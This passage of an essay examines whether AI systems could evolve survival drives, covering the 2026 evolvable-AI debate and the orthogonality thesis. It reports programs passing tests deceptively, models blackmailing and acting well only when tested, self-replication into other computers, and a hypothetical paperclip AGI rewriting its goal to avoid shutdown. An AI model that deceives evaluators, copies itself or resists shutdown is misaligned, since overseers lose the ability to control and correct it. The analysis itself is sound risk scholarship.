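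Critics of Boudry and Friederich argue that a capable AI system might hide its selfish motives from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to have anything to hide. But Ofria's programs evolved to pass a test deceptively without having any motives. The test removed every fast program it caught, so the only fast programs left were the ones it missed.

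### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish two kinds of evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an "ecosystem" scenario, as in Tierra, selection favors whatever helps a system spread in an open environment. The researchers expect cheating, parasitism and deception to arise reliably in ecosystem scenarios, even among very simple systems.

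Their categories are close to Boudry and Friederich's domestic and feral systems. The two sides disagree mainly about how easily a domestic system could turn feral. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives one reason to think it would be easy. Farmers bred cows for more milk, which didn't help the cows escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI system deceive people and get out of their control.

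In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because, unlike a chess program, an agent that is good at writing code and running computers has skills it could use to escape. But Boudry is right that selection for intelligence wouldn't by itself make a system inclined to escape.

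Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that "breeding" is the right word when no one is in charge. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves, so anyone can copy and modify the models. One group of users may select for engagement, and another for the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred plants and animals without a common plan, and that their different tastes produced very different dogs. Such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems would end up with the same personality. His answer is less reassuring about traits that help a system spread regardless of what its users want, such as being hard to replace.

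Boudry published a shorter version of his case in the same journal. In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand their inner workings, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But some of the AI models in the blackmail experiments may have behaved well only when they recognised a test, which dogs don't do.

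Müller and colleagues add that AI systems can already copy themselves. They cite one study in which systems did so without explicit prompting, and another in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They say this ability didn't evolve but makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

Copying alone isn't enough, though, because selection can't act on a model whose copies are all identical. Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as only marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they spread without mutating. Agents built on language models could vary even if the model itself stayed the same. The OpenLife agents left notes for their future selves, and a copy that received such notes could inherit a useful trick. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to an agent that rewrites its own instructions, skills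 and memory while it works. An agent that could also copy these to new computers would have variation and inheritance.

Even then, Boudry expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe. He observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt the feral ones. As an exception, he notes that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction. Those hunters had other things to eat, whereas a parasite usually dies with its host. Feral AI systems would be like parasites if they needed people to run power stations and repair computers, but more like the hunters if they could do without people.

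### What selection would and wouldn't favour

Selection among AI systems would favour whatever helped a line of systems persist and multiply. This needn't involve wanting anything. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes a grid of simple cells that had no objective or training and passed their settings on to their neighbours. In most versions that limited how much a cell could spread, cells kept dying but others replaced them, and the population stayed roughly stable for 1,000 generations.

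A more capable system in a changing environment would probably do better with something like a drive. An agent that looked for computing time whenever it ran short would outlast one that followed a fixed routine. Selection could make agents want the means of survival without making them want descendants, much as it gave humans a taste for sugar. But such indirect wants work best for creatures with a limited grasp of cause and effect. A language model understands far more about copying than any early human did about genes, so selection might sometimes favour agents that aim directly to make copies of themselves.

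Competition would not necessarily give AI systems a fear of death. If an agent could delete itself to free enough memory for two new copies of itself, selection would favour doing so. Hendrycks makes the same point about a worker bee, which dies when it stings an intruder but protects relatives that share its genes. He therefore says that selfishness doesn't always involve self-preservation or a search for power.

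Human motives are even less likely to evolve from scratch. Status helped our ancestors get food and mates, but software has no mates, and programs that never meet the same rivals twice would gain nothing from a reputation. Jealousy, disgust at rotten food and love for a helpless baby all solved problems that a program doesn't have. An agent that often faced sudden attempts to delete it might evolve a coordinated emergency response, which would serve some of the functions of human fear but could otherwise be very unlike it.

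However, if the first feral agents were language models, they would already have patterns learned from human text before selection began, such as the "desperate" pattern that made a model more likely to blackmail Kyle, and habits of helpfulness from post-training. One of Boudry's readers remarks that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Selection might keep helpfulness if it persuaded people to leave an agent running, and remove it if it wasted computing time. Ambition learned from human writing could spread in the same way, so a human-like motive could come partly from training and partly from selection.

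### Copying, inheritance and reward

Whether competition would produce survival drives depends on who controls copying, how faithfully traits pass from one system to the next, and what the environment rewards. The table below uses the 200 offices to show how much each factor can matter. In every row, half of the assistants are hard to replace at the start. In every row but the last, offices give up 20% of the easy-to-replace assistants and 10% of the hard-to-replace ones each month.

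| How offices choose | Hard-to-replace share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| They copy assistants from one another | 80% | 94% |
| They buy new designs, half of each kind, whatever was popular before | 64% | 66% |
| They get every replacement from one supplier, which offers only the easy kind | 14% | 4% |
| They copy from one another but give up 30% of the hard kind each month, because they now check the record format | 17% | 4% |

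In the second row, where there is no inheritance, the hard-to-replace kind still becomes more common because each one lasts longer, but its share levels off at two thirds. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that even changes like this, without reproduction, can count as Darwinian evolution. But success in one generation doesn't affect the designs in the next, so the assistants can't become steadily harder to remove the way bacteria become more resistant to a drug.

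The supplier in the third row succeeds only because no assistant can spread without it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to have complete control over the copying of AI systems, because partial control would select for systems that evade it, as Ofria's test did. Boudry thinks the danger is further off but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

Companies currently decide which models to train and release, and they usually retrain a model that behaves badly, so the conditions for a survival drive like an animal's are mostly absent. AI products already face pressure to be popular with users and hard to give up, but this pressure can shape them without giving any of them a wish to survive.

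Rana and Singh suggest checking each AI system for the conditions that allow evolution: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its instructions or memory persist, how it produces variations, what determines which versions survive, and what access it has to the outside world. They would also require developers to record each agent's ancestry. If later versions became harder to shut down even though nobody had selected for that, developers could use these records to check whether the trait had built up over generations or been there from the start.

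## Whether a mind without drives has reason to adopt an arbitrary goal

Even if AI systems never compete to survive, people can still build a machine and give it a goal. Step 5 of the argument is that a mind without human-like motives would have no reason to adopt an arbitrary goal. This is true on some ordinary meanings of "reason" and "arbitrary" but not on others.

### Reasons, and ways of being arbitrary

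Suppose a man shouts at a colleague. His wife says the reason is that he slept only three hours, which is a cause. He says his reason was that the colleague left his name off a report, which is a motive. But his name was on the report, so he had no good reason to shout, meaning no justification.

A goal can be arbitrary because someone picked it at random, or because no argument supports it. A charity that drew the name of a disease from a hat might end up trying to cure malaria, a goal supported by excellent arguments. An engineer might think for months before building Bostrom's sand-counter, whose goal no argument supports.

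If "reason" means a cause, step 5 is false for both kinds of arbitrary goal. The sand-counter counts sand because an engineer built it to do so, and that would still be true if she had picked the goal at random.

If "reason" means a justification, step 5 is false of some random goals, such as curing malaria. By definition, no argument supports an unsupported goal, but this is true whether or not a mind has drives. There could still be a good reason to *adopt* such a goal. If a billionaire promised to build a hospital as soon as someone came to care about counting sand, the hospital would justify the change, although counting sand would be as pointless as before.

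If "reason" means whatever motivates an agent, the answer depends on what the mind already wants. A mind that wants something will adopt a new goal if it expects the change to help it get what it wants. Only a mind that wants nothing would have no motive to adopt any goal, and it would have no motive to refuse one. Step 4 is only that a synthetic mind would lack *human-like* motives, so step 5 doesn't follow from it.

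### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis implies that a very intelligent mind could have a goal that no reason supports.

The formula for expected utility shows why these skills might be separate from goals. It contains forecasts, $P_A(o)$, and utilities, $U(o)$, and an engineer can change one without changing the other. Suppose a factory's planning system forecasts that one method will certainly make 500 paperclips, while another has a 60% chance of making 1,000 and otherwise makes none. If the system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it picks the second method, which makes 600 on average. If the engineer puts a minus sign in front of every utility, the goal becomes to make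 as few as possible, and the system picks the first method using the same forecasts.

The classic support for this separation comes from the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Knowing that a cliff is high keeps a walker back only if she wants to avoid falling. Hume thought someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without reasoning badly. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

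Many philosophers think, contrary to Hume, that some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can motivate by themselves. Bostrom argues that his thesis could hold even if they are right, for any of three reasons. A machine might have the motivating belief but also a built-in desire strong enough to outweigh it. It might become extremely intelligent without forming the belief. Or engineers might build a system so unlike a person that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, yet still steered events towards a chosen result.

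In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since a machine that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

For the remaining goals, Armstrong points to AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that collects as much reward as possible in any environment it might face. AIXI works equally well whatever earns the reward, but no real computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent succeeded, such a machine would be possible.

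Someone who denies the thesis will answer that the designer would fail. Armstrong replies that they must then accept that, for some goal, a human society with huge resources and a million years could never build an efficient machine that pursued it, even under threat of destruction. They must also accept that no training or evolution could produce such a machine, and that the society couldn't pursue the goal efficiently itself. This doesn't prove the thesis, but the last claim is hard to believe about a goal such as making paperclips, because companies already do that for money.

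Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* builds on the same observation. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a lot of them without any special trouble. We would still remember to eat, and we would study metallurgy if it helped. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning. Arbital concludes that agents are as "tractable" as their goals, meaning an agent need be no harder to build than its problem is to solve. The weak form of the thesis is that a paperclip-wanting agent is possible, and the strong form adds that it needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient. Neither form covers impossible tasks, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

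If Anyone Builds It's *Orthogonality* gives a similar example of someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family, and who wouldn't stop just because cubes are boring. A fair objection is that the person is motivated by love of family, not love of cubes. But that love doesn't need a further motive to sustain it, and a machine's interest in cubes could work the same way.

Critics also say that this kind of reasoning proves too much. They argue that if the range of possible minds includes some that want only paperclips, it must also include some that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps it does, but a mind that got its sums wrong would build bridges that fell down. Wanting paperclips doesn't cause such errors, since the mind needs correct sums to make paperclips.

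### Possible minds and likely ones

The thesis is about which minds could exist, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal might be very hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part. If Anyone Builds It makes the same distinction and adds that any training method will produce some preferences more easily than others.

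A language model is unlikely to have counting sand as a final goal, because its training text contains a great deal about money, love and justice and very little about people who pursue that goal. The thesis is compatible with this and with the evidence that models pick up human-like preferences from human writing.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts even some of the claims about possibility. In comments on the Arbital page, he calls 99% confidence in the orthogonality thesis far too high. He thinks that systems that simply want to reproduce and gain influence might have a basic advantage over others, and that powerful systems might be able to keep only certain goals stable, such as goals about their own sensory input. He thinks the thesis is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, so most ways for it to fail would be bad news for people. Rejecting the thesis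 therefore doesn't guarantee that clever machines would be kind.

### Nobody there to refuse

Step 5 suggests a mind that is offered a goal and asks why it should accept it. People do this when an employer gives them a pointless task, because they existed before the task and already wanted other things. A machine that has its goal from the start has no earlier desires by which to judge it.

In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), Yudkowsky criticises the picture he once held. He repeats a tutor's story about a student who wrote a program as a cookie recipe, starting with an instruction to preheat the oven, as though somebody inside the computer would read and understand it. He thinks people make the same mistake when they expect an AI system to look over its program and throw out the parts it dislikes. The program makes all the system's decisions, including any decision to throw out part of the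 program. Engineers can build a machine that reviews its own goals, but they also have to build the standard it uses.

*No Universally Compelling Arguments*, from Read the Sequences, claims that whether an argument convinces a mind depends on how that mind works. For any machine that changes its output after hearing a certain argument, an engineer could build a nearly identical one with an extra part that changes the output back. The essay adds that removing every assumption and preference from a mind would leave "a rock" rather than a perfectly open mind guided only by reason.

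Humans don't start with reasons for their basic wants either. A newborn wants milk without first judging whether it is worth wanting. By the time a child can ask whether food, comfort and company are worth having, she already wants all three, and she uses wants like these to judge everything else. So a mind can have a first goal without needing a reason for it.

### Whether a rational mind would see what is worth doing

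Moral realists think that some things are worth doing regardless of what anyone wants. Many also think that a sufficiently rational mind would discover this, much as it would discover mathematical truths, and would give up an arbitrary goal such as counting grains of sand.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be real and that he will feel it. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and the example seems to support the view that a preference can be irrational without resting on a mistake about the facts.

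The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man who is indifferent to his suffering on future Tuesdays. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes her version, in which the man's mind changes every Tuesday so that he feels detached from pain, like a monk walking on hot coals, and it is therefore sensible for him to schedule an operation for that day. Chappell replies that this man suffers less on Tuesdays. To test for real indifference, Chappell gives the man a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, in a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. Picking Wednesday would show that he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, while if he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as ever.

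Chappell's test seems to preserve Parfit's judgement, but it doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis. The man who picks Tuesday may be an excellent planner who finds the best surgeon and the cheapest flight. Bostrom says such a man could be irrational without being unintelligent, which is why he defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. Parfit also had to assume that such a man could exist, because he used the case to show that someone could be well informed and consistent and still want something absurd.

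Kant and his followers connect reason and morality more closely. Alan Gewirth gave a modern version of their argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978), which Armstrong cites as an example of the view he opposes. Gewirth argued that any agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them. It claims this right only because it is an agent, so to be consistent it must grant the same right to every other agent.

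The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. The delivery robot needs a charged battery, but it can plan to get one, and even fight for one, without having any view about whether others ought to let it. If it claims no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to others.

A realist could drop Gewirth's argument and claim only that a brilliant machine would learn the moral truth. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a machine might do so, and expects such a machine to do very well in a written ethics exam. It could likewise learn to predict which jokes people find funny without being amused. To conclude that the machine would behave well, the realist must also claim that nobody can fully understand what is right without being moved to do it.

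People often do things they believe are wrong, which counts against this addition. The realist can answer that these people are weak-willed or don't fully understand morality. But a machine could have either failing and still design power stations, because neither prevents people from being good engineers.

### Thinking about one's own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear AI use two different ideas of intelligence. The prediction that machines will escape human control assumes something like human intelligence but more of it, whereas the claim that intelligence can go with any goal refers only to skill at reaching a goal that somebody has supplied. Müller and Cannon accept each claim under its own definition of intelligence but deny that the two together show that AI threatens human existence.

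Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking which battles matter and may give one up to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Those who fear AI expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. These people seem to assume, however, that it will never think that winning by good play is more honourable, that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it would have the first kind of thought but never the second.

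The Go machine could know that stabbing hurts, which would help it predict that the victim would scream and the police would come. It could even work out which actions people consider honourable. But it might lack any tendency to act on this knowledge when doing so wouldn't improve its chances of winning.

A general who abandons a battle because she still wants to win the war has changed her means but kept her end. To ask whether the war is worth fighting, she would need to care about something besides victory, such as her soldiers' lives.

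Müller and Cannon are right that people also change their ends. A banker may decide that her career is empty and become a nurse. But she probably judges the two careers by things she already cares about, such as being useful to others. A machine with many partial wants, like those shard theory predicts, could revise its goals in the same way, but one with a single final goal would have nothing else to judge that goal by.

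They consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument they criticise: that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one, and that a machine could see that its goal was bad without being motivated to change it. They reply that each assumption would need its own defence. The Go machine example relies only on the second, which is compatible with moral realism. A person can believe that winning at Go is objectively trivial and still expect a machine built to win to keep trying.

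Their criticism does refute the view that a superintelligent machine would *inevitably* keep its original goal. Whether a machine revises its goals depends on its other goals and how it was designed to reflect. They also accept that a machine with only the soldier's kind of intelligence could do great damage, so the distinction matters less in practice than it first appears to.

### An agent that rewrites its own goal

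Even a machine with a single goal might choose to replace it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that wants only paperclips and has become about as intelligent as a person. Its programmers are considering switching it off because they fear it will one day turn them into paperclips. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was too powerful to stop. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

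A machine built to make paperclips could have reason to adopt a new goal if this made its programmers more likely to leave it on. Suppose, to use invented figures, that with its present goal it has a 10% chance of being left on, in which case it will make 1,000,000 paperclips. Its expected output is $0.1\cdot 1{,}000{,}000=100{,}000$. With the new goal it would make only 400,000 if left on, but the chance of being left on would be 95%. Its expected output would then be 380,000, so changing its goal would serve its present goal better than keeping it.

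The machine can't get the same benefit by keeping its goal and acting kindly, because the programmers are responding to the goal itself. Miller and colleagues therefore think an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of what it wants. Robert Frank's account of anger and guilt has the same structure, since a conscience helps a restaurant manager find a partner only if the partner can recognise it.

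An agent might even have a motive to adopt a completely pointless goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip-maker expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it visibly changes itself to hate green paperclips. The enemies then torment it by making huge numbers of green paperclips, which is what its original self would have wanted. This hatred is an arbitrary goal that a mind with no human drives has a clear motive to adopt, so the example is a counterexample to step 5.

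Miller and colleagues use such cases against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any goal can go with any level of intelligence in *every* environment. A more intelligent agent understands bargaining better, so its eventual goal will depend partly on its intelligence. If many similar agents had to compete fiercely for the means of survival, they might all end up with nearly the same goal, one suited to gaining allies and deterring enemies. This argument doesn't affect the weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment, because an agent with no powerful rivals could keep its original goal.

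A series of such changes can also defeat the original goal. Suppose the paperclip-maker forms an alliance with an agent that wants thumbtacks, and each comes to care equally about both products. A stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. The allies may agree, because the extra thumbtacks now make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip-maker accepted each change willingly, but it now wants to rid the world of paperclips. It could have prevented this only by making its first change on the condition that later changes also satisfy its original goal.

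### Values as filters

Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks intelligence can't work without values. He starts from the frame problem, which is how an agent can find the few facts and options that matter without examining all the others. De Sousa thought emotions help people solve this problem.

A computer that checked a billion billion sequences per second would need more than $10^{63}$ years to check all $30^{60}$ sequences in his chess example. Everyday tasks have even more possibilities. If a language model chose each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be $10{,}000^{500}=10^{2000}$ possible answers.

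No agent can search through every possibility and rank them all by a final goal. Heylighen argues that living things avoid this problem because their many values act as filters. A thirsty animal notices signs of water and ignores most of the landscape. He thinks language models pick up a similar filter, along with human values, by learning which continuations are plausible. In his view, a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never suggest human flesh as raw material, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a plausible continuation.

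This is a strong argument that an intelligent agent needs some way to tell promising steps from useless ones before it reaches its goal, but it doesn't show which values the agent must have. Chess programs typically score positions partly by counting pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns, so that they can ignore most bad moves early. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all her pieces. A program for that game also needs to ignore bad moves, but it has to score positions very differently.

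A machine that aims to count grains of sand would also need to pay attention to tides, sieves and the boundaries of beaches. It could learn this by finding out what helps it count, without also learning that people matter. The frame problem therefore implies that an intelligence must filter out irrelevant information, but the filter could still serve a strange goal.

Heylighen's case is stronger when he limits it to language models, which learn what is relevant and what people value from the same text. This makes them unlikely to want only sand or paperclips. But even in these models, values can change while abilities remain. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to talk of harming people but could still program. Heylighen also worries that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material with which to blackmail the user's boss. A filter that allows this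 plan selects for plausible actions, including some that are wrong.

He also argues that no machine could pursue a single goal to the limit, because it could never list everything that might get in the way. For a paperclip factory, he lists nesting birds, sunspots and concrete rot, among other things. This is a good reason to doubt that any machine will find the best possible plan. But a machine could still pursue paperclips with plans that were good enough, just as people get rich without listing everything that could ruin them.

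### A mind with no goals

A built-in final goal, even an arbitrary one such as counting grains of sand, is a drive in a broad sense, because it is a lasting push towards an outcome that the agent didn't choose by reasoning. A "mind without drives" might lack only human drives, or it might have no built-in goals at all. Only a mind with no built-in goals would fit step 5's description of a mind with no motive to adopt anything.

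In the theory of expected utility, such a mind would give every outcome the same value, $c$. The probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to 1, so the expected utility of every action would be

$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,c=c$$

Every action ties with every other, including doing nothing, accepting a goal and refusing one. The theory gives this mind no basis for choosing.

A mind without drives might still produce behaviour, since a network can turn an input into an output without preferring one output to another. But the mind would have trouble thinking things through, because thinking requires choosing which question to work on, and no question would matter more to it than any other. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a bare computer chip. If someone tells it to do whatever it wants, nothing happens, because it contains nothing that could use the freedom.

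Nearly all of the agents that Kozachek and Srivastava told to "Do what you want" opened the files, so unlike a mind without drives, they had at least a tendency to look around, left by their training.

A completely goalless mind would therefore not reject a proposed goal as pointless, because to do so it would have to care whether its goals had a point. If engineers reprogrammed it to count grains of sand, it would count them, and before the change it would have had no motive to resist.

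### Whether evolved values are any less arbitrary

The argument's last step treats human goals as well founded and a machine's as arbitrary. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives reason to doubt this contrast. She starts by comparing judgements that people in very different cultures tend to share with opposite judgements that hardly anyone makes.

| Common judgement | Its opposite |
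|---|---|
| That something would help you survive is a reason to do it | That something would help you survive is a reason not to do it |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers than to our own children |
| If someone treats you well, you have a reason to treat them well | If someone treats you well, you have a reason to harm them |

Creatures that lived by the judgements on the right of the table would walk off cliffs and neglect their young, so they would leave few descendants. Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than finished judgements, which need language and vary with upbringing. She thinks reflection and culture then build on these tendencies. She accepts that the biological account is partly speculative, but the examples in the table depend on very little of it.

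Her dilemma is for moral realists. If natural selection had nothing to do with the independent truth about value, then it pushed our values in directions unrelated to that truth, and it would be remarkable luck if they were correct. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value, they are making a scientific claim, which she thinks is a bad one because parents who fed their children left more descendants whether or not feeding children was objectively good.

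Realists have answered in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes evolved to track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers the claim that, roughly, pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad. If this is true, selection has led us to a correct belief by making us like pleasure and dislike pain. If it is false, many of our values are mistaken, and a realist can accept that. Skarsaune thinks evolution gives realists no new reason to worry in either case.

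His argument shows that evolved values could be correct, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether they are. Someone who started with the judgements on the right-hand side of the table could say, with equal confidence, that if those judgements are true, her own history led her to the truth.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another reply, which is that Street's reasoning would also undermine the idea that evidence gives us reason to believe things, whatever our attitudes. That conclusion would be hard to accept, but Street could accept it and say that reasons for belief also depend on what we care about. The reply would then show how far her view extends without showing that it is false.

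Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on its attitudes, including those it would have after careful reflection. On this view, a mother who loves her children has a reason to feed them, and a machine that cares only about counting sand has just as real a reason to count it. A mind that cares about nothing has no reasons. Nothing outside human attitudes would support human drives, so in that sense they would be as arbitrary as the machine's goal.

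Selection favoured some human wants over others for many generations, so they are not random. People also can't change them on a whim, so they are not arbitrary in that sense either. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a bird that loves vanilla seed and can't make itself prefer chocolate. A machine's goal of counting sand could be just as fixed, even if its engineers had chosen it by rolling dice.

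A person has one advantage over the sand-counter, because she has many values and can use some to criticise others. She can notice that her fear of strangers conflicts with her sense of fairness and try to overcome the fear. This makes her values more coherent, though someone who started with very different values could reach an equally coherent set by the same method.

Designed goals can have their own advantage, because people can debate them in advance. An engineer who wants a robot to carry medicine between hospital wards can explain why this is worth doing before she builds it, and her colleagues can disagree. Natural selection spread the taste for sugar without anyone first considering whether sugar was worth wanting.
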